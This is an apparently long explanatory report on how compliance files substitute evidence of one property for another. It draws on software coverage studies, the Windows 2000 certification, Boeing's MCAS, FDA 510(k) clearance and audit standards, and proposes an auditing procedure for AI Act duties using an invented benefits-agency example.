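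Energy certificates are not on the list of banned practices. Under the directive, "100% of energy used to produce this packaging comes from renewable sources" is a specific claim, so the ban on vague green claims does not cover it. Commission officials say that whether a company may use the claim depends on the presentation and the evidence, but the directive has no rule on whether certificates from June are good enough evidence for energy used in December. A company may not give the impression that it uses only renewable energy if several of its facilities still run on fossil fuels, but this rule does not define what counts as using renewable energy.

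### Naming a substitute in the law

Legislators made the inspector's work much easier by naming offsets in the directive. The Frankfurt judges had to consider leases in Paraguay and what consumers expect of the year 2050, whereas an inspector applying the directive only has to establish that a company claims a product is neutral and that the claim is based on offsets. The rule also bars companies with excellent credits from making the claim, which seems acceptable because they can still describe what they paid for.

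A ban of this kind works only against substitutes that legislators already know about. Companies had sold "neutral" products for years, and courts had heard the arguments, before the EU put offsets on its list. The Commission's list of insufficient AI disclosures takes a similar approach in non-binding guidance. With a binding rule that source citations do not count as marking, an inspector could reject the benefits agency's entry at once, but the rule would not cover server logs if the team offered those instead.

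## Test coverage, assurance levels and equivalence in software certification

EU legislators refused to accept offsets as proof of neutrality, but regulators of software and medical devices often accept, or even require, evidence of a different property from the one they care about, because that one is too hard to measure before release. An aviation authority can't watch thirty years of flights before it certifies an autopilot, but it can check how engineers tested the code.

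Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, distinguishes reliability from safety in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), and the distinction helps to explain where such evidence falls short. *Reliability* is the probability that something does what its specification requires, for a given time and under given conditions. *Safety* is the absence of accidents. A heater that often fails to switch on is unreliable but may be safe.

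A system can also be reliable and unsafe. In December 1999, NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander, probably because its software treated the jolt of the unfolding legs as a touchdown and shut off the engines about 40 metres above the surface. The legs moved as designed and the software worked as specified, but the specification did not require it to ignore that jolt.

Certification evidence mostly concerns conformity to a specification, so it is closer to evidence of reliability than of safety. It supports a safety claim only if the specification suits the conditions in which people will use the product.

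### Code coverage and the power to find faults

*Structural coverage* is the share of a program's code that a set of tests runs. Engineers want tests that are likely to reveal faults, which requires coverage because a test can't reveal a fault in code it never runs. But a test can run a faulty line without producing a wrong result.

For the most critical aircraft software, the avionics standard DO-178 requires a demanding form of test coverage called *modified condition/decision coverage*, or MC/DC. A condition is a true-or-false expression, and a decision combines conditions into one result. The tests must make every condition and every decision come out both true and false, and show that each condition can change the decision's result by itself.

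Testing every combination of ten conditions would take 1,024 tests. MC/DC usually needs about eleven, which makes it practical for real software.

In a simplified example, a pump that gives a patient medicine must not give an extra dose if the alarm level is 2 or higher.

```
allow = (alarm <= 2) and requested
if allow:
    give_extra_dose()
```

The programmer should have written "less than 2" but wrote "less than or equal to 2".

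| Alarm level | Dose requested | What the pump does | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Yes | Gives the dose | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | Gives nothing | Yes |
| 0 | No | Gives nothing | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | Gives the dose | No |

The first three tests achieve full MC/DC. The second differs from the first only in the alarm condition, the third differs from the first only in the request, and each change alters the result. All three tests pass, but the pump still gives a dose at alarm level 2.

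*The Risks of Coverage-Directed Test Case Generation* (Gay, Staats and colleagues, 2015) lists this mistake among ten faults in early versions of two parts of an infusion pump's software.

Researchers use *mutation testing* to measure how well coverage predicts a set of tests' ability to find faults. A tool makes many copies of a program, each with one small deliberate fault, such as a changed comparison. The researchers count how many faulty copies the tests expose.

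Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, studied five Java programs, the largest with 724,000 lines of code. They assembled 31,000 test suites of fixed sizes, from three tests to 3,000, by drawing at random from the tests the developers had written. They measured three kinds of coverage, including one closely related to MC/DC.

Suites with higher coverage exposed many more faults, but they also tended to contain more tests. When Inozemtseva and Holmes compared only suites of the same size, the link weakened. For Joda Time, a program for handling dates, the rank correlation fell from at least 0.80 to about zero. For Apache POI, which handles Microsoft documents, it fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, so coverage still helped predict effectiveness there. The stricter kinds of coverage predicted effectiveness no better than counting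 the statements that had run.

These results warrant caution for two reasons. The suites rarely reached very high coverage, so the experiment provides little evidence about the full coverage that avionics engineers must achieve. Later, Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020), including Holmes, argued that researchers should not hold suite size fixed, as this experiment did. Developers normally raise coverage by adding tests, and those extra tests do find faults.

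Gay and colleagues' study was closer to the avionics case. They used four systems from the manufacturer Rockwell Collins, two for cockpit displays and two for flight guidance, as well as a NASA model of a shuttle docking and the two parts of the infusion pump. They created 250 faulty versions of each. They then compared tests that a tool had generated to achieve MC/DC with random tests of the same total length. The table gives the median results when they checked only the program's outputs, as is usual.

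| System | MC/DC achieved by targeted tests | Faults found by targeted tests | Faults found by random tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cockpit display, part 1 | 100% | 18.6% | 36.0% |
| Cockpit display, part 2 | 95.3% | 79.8% | 86.0% |
| Vertical flight guidance | 100% | 59.3% | 78.2% |
| Lateral flight guidance | 100% | 79.8% | 93.4% |
| Shuttle docking | 91.9% | 23.3% | 2.0% |
| Infusion pump, management | 92.4% | 31.6% | 11.3% |
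| Infusion pump, alarms | 91.3% | 40.5% | 14.6% |

For the first cockpit display, tests with perfect coverage missed more than four-fifths of the faults. Random tests did better on all four avionics systems but much worse on the other three systems, where large parts of the program run only after a sequence of events that random inputs seldom produce.

*Masking* is part of the explanation. Suppose a fault makes an intermediate value *x* false when it should be true, and the next line computes "*x* or *c*". If *c* is true, the result is true either way, so the fault never reaches the output. The tool produced short tests that changed a few inputs and left the rest at zero or false, so they exercised the code just enough to count as coverage. Random tests ran longer and varied all the inputs.

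A stricter version of the criterion also requires the effect of each condition to reach something the tester checks. This version raised the share of faults found in the first cockpit display from 18.6% to 90.5%, but it was harder to satisfy, and the tests for the docking system reached only about half of the criterion's targets.

The real faults in the pump were harder for the targeted tests to find than the artificial ones. In the management software, a median of 1.8% of the MC/DC tests failed, compared with 27.3% of the random tests. Several of these faults were omissions, which coverage measures can't detect because they only track whether tests exercise code that exists. For example, the developers had written no code to handle requests to start and cancel an infusion that arrived together.

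Aviation regulators don't rely on coverage alone, because DO-178 also requires tests derived from the software's requirements. Engineers then use coverage to find code that those tests missed. A tester working from the pump's requirement would naturally try alarm level 2, because the behaviour should change there. Coverage is useful in this role. Gay and colleagues cite a study by Dupuy and Leveson which found that MC/DC improved a set of tests based on requirements. In their own experiment, Gay and colleagues took random tests and kept just enough to preserve the MC/DC coverage. On the avionics systems, the resulting suites usually found slightly more faults than purely random suites of the same size.

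One concern is that developers will use a tool to generate tests directly for coverage, because that is cheaper, and then report the same 100% coverage. An assessor therefore needs to know where the tests came from. Even good tests based on requirements would not have saved the Mars lander if nobody had written down that the software must ignore the jolt from the legs.

### The Windows 2000 security certificate

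In October 2002, Microsoft's Windows 2000 operating system received a certificate at *Evaluation Assurance Level* 4 (EAL4) under the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products. Buyers easily confuse the assurance level with the other part of a certificate, the security requirements the product was evaluated against. The level, from EAL1 to EAL7, indicates how rigorously evaluators examined the product. The requirements come from another document, often a standard package called a *protection profile*.

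In *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, Jonathan Shapiro, a computer scientist then at Johns Hopkins University, explained why the assurance level means little by itself. A customer might need software that always paints the screen black, he wrote, but a vendor could build software that very reliably paints it red and have it certified at EAL4. The certificate would be accurate even though the software was useless to that customer. This is close to Leveson's point about reliability, since the product would meet a specification that is wrong for the job.

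The specification for Windows 2000 was the National Security Agency's *Controlled Access Protection Profile* (1999). It was meant for a "non-hostile and well-managed user community" and to protect against accidental or casual attempts to breach security. The agency stated that the profile was not intended to protect against determined, well-funded attackers. The profile also assumes that every other system the computer communicates with is under the same management and follows the same security policy.

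A computer on a closed office network might satisfy that last assumption, but one connected to the internet does not, because it exchanges data with strangers' machines. Shapiro translated the profile into advice that customers keep the computer off the internet, not run email, and not install software unless they completely trust the developer.

Elsewhere in the profile, however, the agency described the level of risk as "moderate" and called products that met the profile suitable for commercial and government environments. In *Windows 2000 declared secure*, a mailing-list discussion that November, Shapiro (2002) called the word "moderate" very unfortunate and blamed a kind of grade inflation among the people who write such standards. When another participant pointed out that businesses did consider EAL4 products good enough, Shapiro replied that attackers routinely broke into them.

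Shapiro's criticism of the profile is sound, but he overstated his criticism of the evaluation. He wrote that EAL4 involves a lot of paperwork and that evaluators need not examine the software at all. The National Information Assurance Partnership's *Validation Report Microsoft Corporation Windows 2000* (2002), the official record of the evaluation, states that the laboratory ran Microsoft's entire automated test suite on five configurations, then devised its own tests for areas it thought Microsoft had covered poorly. The evaluation also allowed for users who might try to get around the access controls, though it assumed competent, honest administrators and a single organisation in charge of the whole network.

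The US government body that issued the report stated that its validation was not an endorsement of the product. Microsoft (2002), by contrast, announced that the certificate covered the broadest set of "real-world scenarios" of any operating system and demonstrated a commitment to more secure systems. The scenarios were functions that companies use, such as virtual private networks and single sign-on. But Microsoft did not mention that the profile assumed a friendly environment, so a reader could easily take "real-world" to include real-world attackers.

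In August 2003, less than a year later, the Blaster worm spread across the internet through a flaw in Windows 2000 and Windows XP. The certificate did not cover computers that strangers could reach, so the worm did not prove it wrong, but the certificate was also poor evidence that such computers were secure. An evaluation at EAL7 against the same profile would have given more confidence that Windows 2000 met the same requirements, but it would still have assumed a network without strangers.

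A buyer with a closed, well-run network could reasonably have relied on the certificate. Other buyers needed a further argument that the product would withstand the attacks it was likely to face, which the evaluation did not provide.

### MCAS and the pilot Boeing expected

Boeing's 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which tended to push the nose up in some conditions. To counter this, Boeing added a software function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down.

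The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS acted on the reading of only one at a time, so a false reading from that sensor could cause MCAS to push the nose down during a normal climb. In its review of the redesigned aircraft, the FAA (2021) listed the use of a single sensor as the first safety issue.

A manufacturer can protect an aircraft against such a fault through *redundancy*, for example by having the software compare two sensors and do nothing if they disagree. The manufacturer can also rely on the pilots to notice and correct the fault. Boeing relied on the pilots in its safety assessment, and the response it assumed from them affected how much protection the design needed.

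The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) reconstructs Boeing's reasoning about the hazard posed by MCAS. Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise an unwanted movement of the stabiliser, counter it immediately with the controls and, if it continued, follow a memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser. It therefore classified unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as a "major" hazard, which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". The classification determines the safety requirements for the design, so a less severe one allows a less protected system.

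The FAA told manufacturers in its guidance to assume that pilots would act immediately to reduce heavy control forces, and Boeing used the same assumptions for all its models. Boeing also had pilots test the MCAS hazard in a simulator.

In those tests, Boeing moved the stabiliser as MCAS would. The pilots saw a control wheel turning, felt the column become heavier and noticed the nose dropping. But Boeing did not simulate the false sensor reading that could set MCAS off, so the pilots saw none of the other warnings that the same reading would trigger in a real aircraft.

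On 29 October 2018, the left sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta read about 20 degrees too high. The captain's control column began to shake, which normally warns of a stall. The speed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit disagreed. MCAS then pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered most of these movements but not the last few, and all 189 people on board died.

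A different crew had flown the same aircraft the day before with the same fault. They eventually switched off the electric stabiliser controls and landed safely, so the response Boeing expected was possible, but they did not respond as immediately as Boeing had assumed. The captain switched the controls off, then on again, and left them off only after the problem returned.

On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines crew faced a sensor error of about 59 degrees. The flight data suggest they used the cutout switches, but the aircraft was already badly out of balance and they had to keep pulling on the column. Later data suggest the switches were no longer in the cutout position. MCAS activated again, and the aircraft crashed with 157 people on board.

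The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous warnings could affect the pilots' response. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, found that the crews' actions did not match the assumption about immediate correction, and that Boeing had not presented MCAS to the FAA as one complete, integrated function. During certification, information about MCAS was removed from the draft manual for flight crews, so the FAA board that assessed training needs did not have complete information about the function.

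The risk depended heavily on the pilots. Suppose, for illustration, that a sensor gives a dangerously false reading once in 100,000 flight hours. If one crew in 1,000 fails to recover, this fault causes an accident every 100 million hours on average. If one crew in three fails, it causes one every 300,000 hours. The sensor is equally reliable in both cases, so an accurate estimate of the risk requires good evidence about how crews respond. Software that compared both sensors would have prevented a single false reading from activating MCAS, whatever the crew did.

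MCAS did what Boeing designed it to do when it received a high reading. In Leveson's terms, the software was reliable even though the aircraft was unsafe. Reliability still mattered, because adding a second sensor, a standard way to make a system more reliable, would also have made the aircraft safer. Boeing's simulator tests showed that pilots could handle a moving stabiliser, but the safety assessment needed evidence that they could handle a failed sensor.

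The benefits agency similarly assumes in its oversight entry that a caseworker will catch the assistant's mistakes, whereas Boeing at least wrote down its assumptions and tested part of them.

### Medical devices cleared by comparison

Most medical devices that need a review before sale in the United States reach the market under section 510(k) of the country's food and drug law. The manufacturer must show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, called the *predicate*, rather than prove from scratch that the device is safe. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. If its technology differs, the manufacturer must also show that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate and raises no different questions of safety.

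Congress wrote this substitute into the law itself when it created the system in 1976. Thousands of devices were already in use, and the law let most of them stay on sale until the FDA could review them. If every new competitor had needed a full review, makers of the older devices would have had the market to themselves, and small improvements would have taken years to reach patients. The full review, *premarket approval*, requires evidence that the device itself is safe and effective, and it remains the rule for most high-risk devices.

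The US Supreme Court distinguished equivalence from safety in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996). Lora Lohr needed emergency surgery after her pacemaker failed, and she sued the manufacturer, Medtronic. She blamed the pacemaker's wire, which the FDA had cleared through the 510(k) route in 1982. Medtronic argued that federal regulation of the device barred her claims under state law. The justices let her claims proceed and quoted the lower court's remark that the 510(k) process "is focused on equivalence, not safety". They noted that the FDA spent an average of 20 hours on a 510(k) review and about 1,200 on a premarket approval.

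A comparison can still be good evidence of safety. If doctors have used a predicate for 20 years with few injuries, and the new device differs only in the shape of its handle, the old record is probably better evidence than a small new trial. In 1990, after the FDA had cleared Medtronic's device, Congress tightened the rules by writing the comparison of safety and effectiveness into the law. The FDA maintains that safety is therefore part of every decision on equivalence.

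Equivalence to an older device, called the predicate, shows that a new device is safe only if the predicate is itself safe, and the FDA may never have tested that directly. In 2011, a committee of the US Institute of Medicine concluded that the FDA's 510(k) process could not evaluate safety and effectiveness as long as its standard was equivalence to older devices, and recommended that the FDA replace it.

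Small differences can also add up, because a cleared device can become the predicate for the next one. Suppose a program finds 95 of every 100 tumours on a set of scans, and each successor finds 2% fewer than the one before. Each step looks minor, but the tenth successor finds about 78. A reviewer can prevent this by comparing each new program with the best earlier one, or by setting a minimum that doesn't depend on any predicate.

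For devices that use AI, similarity to a predicate may be especially weak evidence of safety. Two programs with the same purpose and similar test results can be trained on data from different patients and fail on different patients. The FDA has cleared the great majority of AI-enabled devices through the 510(k) route.

In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) examined 950 AI-enabled devices that the FDA had authorised up to November 2024. They linked 60 of them, about 6%, to 182 recalls. The most common cause was an error in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and recalls were concentrated among devices that had entered the market with little or no clinical evaluation.

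This fits the view that equivalence leaves some problems for patients and doctors to discover, but doesn't prove that view. A recall can involve anything from a dangerous device to a software update, and doesn't mean anybody was hurt. A manufacturer that monitors its products well may also report more problems than a careless one. The study did not compare 510(k) devices with similar ones that went through the stricter review, so it can't show how many of the recalls that review would have prevented.

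Under FDA regulations, a manufacturer may not suggest that 510(k) clearance means official approval of a device, and a device sold with such a claim counts as misbranded. A company can truthfully advertise that the FDA has cleared its program for reading scans, but to claim that the program is safe, it needs evidence about the program itself in the hospitals that will use it.

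## How an auditor finds a substituted property

Financial auditors already have a rule against accepting proof of the wrong thing. Suppose a shoe shop values the stock in its warehouse at €2 million. An auditor who counts 40,000 pairs there has good evidence that the shoes exist. The count doesn't show that they are worth €50 a pair, since they may be out of fashion. It also doesn't show that the shop owns them, since a supplier may be storing them there.

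### The relevance rule in financial auditing

A set of company accounts contains many separate claims, which auditors call *assertions*. PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the standard on evidence for audits of US public companies, sorts them into five categories:

- assets and liabilities exist, and recorded transactions took place
- nothing is missing
- the amounts are right
- the company has the rights to its assets and owes its debts
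- the accounts classify and describe everything properly

Evidence has to be reliable and also relevant, and its relevance depends on how it relates to the assertion the auditor is testing.

Many countries outside the United States base their auditing rules on ISA 500, a standard from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). Australia's standard-setter, the AUASB, explains in its version that evidence that inventory exists "is not a substitute" for evidence of its valuation.

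Where an auditor starts a test also affects which errors she can find. She can check whether a company has exaggerated its debts by examining the debts it recorded. To find debts it left out, she has to look elsewhere, for example at unpaid invoices and later payments. Similarly, an auditor who picks letters from the benefits assistant's log can't find letters that were never logged.

Two more US rules apply to the benefits agency's file. More evidence of the same type cannot make up for poor quality, so a longer log of citations wouldn't strengthen the marking entry. Amendments published in the Federal Register (2024) added that an auditor who uses one procedure for several purposes should achieve each objective. The agency's permission export proves that the assistant can't delete records, but that doesn't satisfy the entry on human oversight.

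In August, IAASB (2026) proposed changes to the international standard, ISA 500, and two related standards. Auditors now only have to consider the relevance and reliability of information, but the changes would require them to evaluate both, according to AUASB's consultation paper *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026). They would also have to avoid favouring evidence that supports the company's version. The consultation closes on 15 December, according to IAASB's *Strengthening the Risk-Based Audit Framework*. IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) sets the end of 2027 as the target for the final text, which would take effect about 18 months later.

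WICPA's *PCAOB publishes guidance related to audit evidence amendments* (2025) reports that a new paragraph of AS 1105 applies in the United States to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025. When a company passes on electronic information it received from someone else, the auditor must either find out where the information came from and whether the company changed it, or test the controls over it. An AI auditor would be wise to do the same with a test report that the benefits agency forwards from its model supplier.

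Financial auditing standards already list the assertions. Nobody has written such a list for the AI Act, so an auditor working under the Act has to determine from the legal text exactly what the evidence should prove.

### An eight-step procedure

The procedure below applies the relevance rule to an AI compliance file. It combines steps from financial auditing, safety engineering and software testing with a few additions. The combination is not a published method, and nobody has tested it.

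| Step | What the auditor does | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rewrites the requirement in fields | Similar to how Buscemi and colleagues break down the Act's duties; the fields are an addition |
| 2 | Writes the team's claim in the same fields and compares them | An addition that applies the relevance rule |
| 3 | Builds a counterexample pair | An addition, related to challenges in safety cases |
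| 4 | Asks for the side claim in writing | Safety cases |
| 5 | Chooses evidence that would differ if the requirement failed | Audit standards and Bayes' rule |
| 6 | Removes the required property in a test copy and checks whether the evidence changes | Adapted from mutation testing |
| 7 | Observes or repeats the control | Audit standards |
| 8 | Shows the evidence to a second reviewer without its label | An addition, similar to blinding in medical trials |

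### Comparing the claim with the requirement

The auditor starts with the current legal text and splits the duty into six fields: who must do what, to which object, for whom, when and under which conditions. She should fill these in before reading the team's entry, or she may adopt the team's wording in her version of the law. Then she enters the team's claim in the same fields.

| Field | Marking: required | Marking: claimed | Oversight: required | Oversight: claimed |
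|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who | The agency, as provider | The agency | The agency, as provider | The agency |
| Does what | Marks output and makes it detectable as AI-generated | Has the assistant cite its sources | Enables people to understand, question, override and stop the system | Withholds write access |
| To which object | Generated text, including letters | Answers to caseworkers | The assistant, including its screens | The assistant's account |
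| For whom | Anyone who later receives the text | Caseworkers | The people who oversee the assistant | Nobody in particular |
| When | From creation, and after common changes such as printing | When the answer appears | Whenever the assistant is in use | On the date of the export |
| Conditions | As far as technically feasible, with some exemptions | None stated | In proportion to risk, autonomy and context | The assistant has no other account |

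Only the first row matches. An auditor could easily miss that the object of the marking duty differs. The agency's logs cover answers that stay on caseworkers' screens, while the letters go to the public.

A mismatch in a single field can be enough to disqualify an entry. The startup's ISO 27001 certificate concerned security, which was the right subject, but it covered the organisation and not the AI system. *Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) gives an example in which only the time is wrong. An organisation assesses an advisory chatbot at launch. Three weeks later, its staff rebuild the index of documents the chatbot draws on, and the rate of made-up answers rises from 4% to 9%. Nobody repeats the assessment, because the underlying model is the same, so the file is accurate only for the chatbot as it was at launch.

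The auditor also needs to know when the law's duties start to apply. Paul and Nandy give 2 August 2026 for the high-risk duties, but the omnibus has postponed them.

Two competent auditors may fill in the fields differently. Buscemi and colleagues accept that their breakdown of the Act is not definitive and that other versions may suit other sectors and risks. If the auditor and the team disagree about what the duty requires, they should settle that first, because no evidence can resolve that disagreement.

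Software can help keep the comparison up to date. *ReqToCode* (Schlathölter, 2026) proposes turning each requirement into a code element that developers refer to wherever they implement or test it. When somebody retires a requirement, developers first see warnings, and later the program stops building until they have dealt with every reference, which could alert a team to a change in the rules. But developers can attach any requirement to any piece of code, so a program that linked the read-only setting to Article 14 would still build without an error.

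### Challenging the link

The auditor can use the mismatches to build a counterexample pair, starting with a letter that has citations but no mark. If she can't think of any system that has the property the team showed but lacks the required one, the team's argument may well be sound, as it is for the rule against deleting records.

Safety engineers look for *defeaters*, which are reasons to doubt a claim. A *rebutting* defeater is a reason to believe the claim is false, such as a detector finding no watermark in a letter that the agency calls marked. An *undercutting* defeater weakens the support for a claim without showing that the claim is false. For example, caseworkers also cite the statute, which weakens the support for the claim that the assistant's letters are marked, but those letters may still have a mark.

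An auditor who finds a counterexample can reject the team's evidence, but she hasn't shown that the agency broke the law.

Bloomfield and colleagues also suggest building a counter case, an argument meant to refute the whole claim. One of the auditor's colleagues could spend an hour arguing that the agency's caseworkers do not oversee the assistant at all. He might cite the daily quota or a form that the assistant fills in before the caseworkers get to it, neither of which appears in the permission export.

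Next, the auditor asks the team to write down its side claim, which here is the reason read-only access would ensure that people can understand, question, override and stop the assistant. A team that has made a mistake may withdraw the entry, produce better evidence that it had left out, or offer a declared equivalent. The benefits team might reply that caseworkers check every answer before acting on it and that software can recognise the letters by their citations, both of which are specific enough to test.

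Under the US standard, the answers of a company's staff are never enough on their own to support a conclusion that a control works. The auditor can also take into account a team's refusal to answer, since AUASB treats a refusal to provide a requested statement as evidence.

Paul and Nandy build a similar demand into their compliance software. The Act requires teams to examine data for "possible biases", and the software checks generated text for these with eight measurable stand-ins. Developers must declare and justify each stand-in and each threshold, and the software records them with the result. A declared stand-in can still be a bad one, but a reviewer can see it and object.

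### Testing the evidence

An auditor rarely knows how often a piece of evidence appears in systems that fail the requirement, but she can decide in advance what would count as a sign of failure. The AUASB calls these signs "deviation conditions" and expects auditors to identify them when they design a test of a control.

A substituted property is easier to find when the claim is more precise. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) gives the example of an image classifier that is supposed to stay accurate when its images contain a specified kind of noise. The auditor can add that noise to the test images and measure the accuracy.

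For the marking duty, the deviation conditions are a letter from the assistant in which the detector finds no mark, and a letter from a caseworker in which it does find one. For oversight, they include a caseworker acting on a wrong answer, and a supervisor who can't withdraw the assistant quickly. The auditor should also set pass thresholds before she sees any results. The Act contains no such numbers, so she has to defend the ones she chooses. In this invented audit, she wants the detector to find the mark in at least 95% of longer letters, caseworkers to catch at least 80% of wrong answers, and a supervisor to be able to withdraw the assistant within 30 minutes.

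The auditor can then test the evidence with a version of mutation testing, in which programmers plant faults in software to see whether their tests detect them. She removes the required property from a copy of the system and checks whether the team's evidence changes. To test marking, she replaces the model with one that adds no watermark and has it draft 50 letters about invented claimants. All 50 letters still cite their sources, so the citations can't be evidence of a mark. If the detector found the mark in 46 letters before the change and in none afterwards, it is responding to the right property.

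To test oversight, the auditor removes the "reject" button and the assistant's reasons from the screen in a copy of the system. She then exports the permission settings again and finds them unchanged. She can do some of these tests by reasoning alone. If every caseworker started approving answers unread, the permission settings would stay the same even though the share of errors they caught would drop to zero.

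If the required property was absent from the start, the auditor can add it and see whether the evidence improves. Whether she adds or removes the property, the experiment tests only the change she made. For example, a watermark detector responds when the watermark disappears, but not when the agency's document software strips the metadata from a PDF.

An auditor should run this kind of experiment on a copy of the assistant, because a fault in the live one could cost a claimant her rent money. Buscemi and colleagues list a related method for checking robustness, in which engineers cause controlled faults in an environment that resembles the live one.

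The auditor also has to see the control at work. According to AS 1105, evidence that an auditor obtains directly is generally more reliable than evidence she obtains indirectly. She can observe staff carrying out a procedure or repeat it herself. Observation shows only what happens at that moment, and people may behave differently when watched, such as a caseworker who reads a file she would usually skip.

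Repeating the control works well for marking. The auditor collects letters in the form applicants receive and runs the detector on them herself. Repeating it doesn't work for oversight, because if she checked the assistant's answers herself, she would measure her own judgement rather than the caseworkers'.

The auditor can avoid this problem by planting errors. Twelve caseworkers each handle 40 invented cases in a training environment, at their normal pace. Five of the assistant's answers in each set are wrong. The caseworkers know that the agency runs such tests, but not which answers are wrong. On another day, the auditor asks a supervisor to remove the assistant from every screen and times how long it takes.

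### Reading the evidence without its label

Finally, the auditor gives the evidence to a competent colleague without the article number or the verdict and asks, "What does this prove?" A colleague who sees the permission export would probably answer that this account can't change any records. That is correct, but it doesn't show the human oversight that the article requires. If the colleague instead describes the requirement, the evidence probably fits.

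The auditor must ask an open question, because "Does this prove human oversight?" would reveal the label that the auditor has just removed. The auditor should leave the technical description in place, because the colleague needs it to understand the document. Detector scores, for example, mean nothing to someone who doesn't know what the detector looks for.

### What the audit finds

The table gives the invented results for the benefits agency. Ten of the 100 letters from the assistant were too short to need a watermark under the code of practice.

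| Duty | Test | Result | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking | Look for citations in 100 letters by the assistant and 100 by caseworkers | Found in 97 and 92 | Citations barely distinguish the two |
| Marking | Run the watermark detector on the 90 longer letters by the assistant | Mark found in 81 (90%) | Most letters carry a mark, but fewer than the 95% required |
| Marking | Run the detector on the caseworkers' 100 letters | Mark found in 1 | Few false alarms |
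| Marking | Look for signed metadata in 60 emailed PDFs by the assistant | Found in none | One of the code's two marks is missing |
| Oversight | Inspect the permission settings | No write access | A caseworker can reject an answer before it takes effect |
| Oversight | Plant 60 wrong answers | Caseworkers catch 27 (45%) | Well below the 80% required |
| Oversight | Count correct answers that caseworkers reject | 21 of 420 (5%) | Caseworkers do not simply reject everything |
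| Oversight | Withdraw the assistant from all screens | 2 hours 40 minutes | Much slower than the 30 minutes allowed |

With only 60 planted errors, the true catch rate could easily be 13 percentage points higher or lower. The margin is probably wider, because errors that the same person handles aren't independent, but the true rate would still be far from 80%.

The watermark came from the model supplier, so the team's entry on marking was partly right by luck. Grading it only "met" or "not met" would hide this, so the auditor needs more than two grades.

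| Finding | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Met | The evidence supports the required property in every field | The detector finds the mark in nearly all the assistant's longer letters and almost no others, and the PDFs keep their metadata |
| Met by a declared equivalent | The rule allows another measure, and the team has named it and shown that it protects at least as well | A shop isolates part of its network until a vendor releases a patch |
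| Partly met | The evidence supports the requirement for some objects, people or times | The letters have a watermark but no metadata |
| A different property shown | The evidence is sound, but no valid argument connects it to the requirement | Citations as proof of marking |
| Nothing shown | The file contains no usable evidence | "Met", with an empty evidence field |

Based on the original file, both of the agency's entries get the grade "a different property shown". After the auditor's own tests, both rise to "partly met". That grade would cover a catch rate of either 45% or 79%, so she should always report the numbers with it.

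It is useful for the team to know whether the finding is "a different property shown" or "nothing shown". If a different property was shown, the team has a working safeguard, which it should keep and file under the right requirement. A manager deciding whether to launch should treat the original requirement as not met in both cases, or teams will start to argue for whichever finding sounds better.

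These grades describe what the evidence supports, not whether anybody broke the law. If the detector had found no mark in any letter, the auditor would also have to report a likely breach. The oversight duty doesn't apply yet, so the gaps there are not a breach.

### Wording that should prompt a check

Some phrases often fit sound and faulty entries equally well, so an auditor who finds one should check what evidence supports it.

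| Phrase | What to check | Innocent reading |
|---|---|---|
| "By design" | Whether anybody tested the design in use | The design rules out the failure, as when an account without write access can't delete records |
| "Covered by our certificate" | Which object, version and requirement the certificate covers | The certificate covers this system and this requirement |
| "A human is in the loop" | Whether that person has the time, knowledge and authority to disagree | The phrase is shorthand, and the file also contains test results |
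| "Fully transparent" | Transparent about what, and to whom | The rule in question requires an explanation, and users get one |
| "Equivalent to" | Whether the rule allows equivalents, and who accepted this one | The team has declared an equivalent and argued for it |
| "Our supplier handles this" | Whether the supplier's measure survives in the finished product | The team has tested its own output |
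| "Not applicable" | Which paragraph the team means, and which exemption | The tool only corrects spelling, so the marking duty doesn't cover it |
| "We have a policy for that" | Whether staff follow the policy, and whether it works | The rule requires a policy |

The list can prompt an auditor to look closer, but it can't rule out a substitution. The agency's marking entry, "every answer carries citations", contains none of these phrases. If auditors relied on the list, teams would also soon learn to avoid the phrases.

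An auditor who picks entries because their wording looks suspicious can't generalise from them to the whole file. If she checks ten such entries and finds five substitutions, she can't conclude that half the file is wrong. Similarly, under AS 1105, an auditor of accounts can't project results from items she selected for a particular characteristic to the remaining items. To estimate the share of substitutions in the whole file, she needs a random sample.

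### What an auditor can do with documents alone

An outside auditor can do most of the procedure with documents alone, without access to the system. This includes comparing the fields, building counterexamples, asking for the side claim, planning the tests and consulting a colleague. These steps are enough to establish that a team has shown a different property or nothing. A verdict of "met" usually requires more, unless the requirement is itself about a document, such as the duty to keep technical documentation.

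The other steps take much longer. If a case takes ten minutes, 12 caseworkers with 40 cases each spend 80 hours on the planted errors, not counting the time to write the cases and analyse the results. Comparing fields for one entry might take an hour or two. It makes sense to do the quick steps for every entry and save the experiments for entries that pass them and could do the most harm if they were wrong. The team can replace the entries that fail the quick steps before running any experiments.

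Paul and Nandy turned the Act's duties into 43 automatic checks and tried them on two companies' systems, where the checks took about 75% less labour than a manual audit. Seven of the checks concern oversight, including whether the system pauses for approval before an irreversible action and whether reviewers can keep up with their queue. The queue check is useful and could expose a quota of 400 cases a day, but none of the seven tests whether reviewers catch a planted wrong answer.

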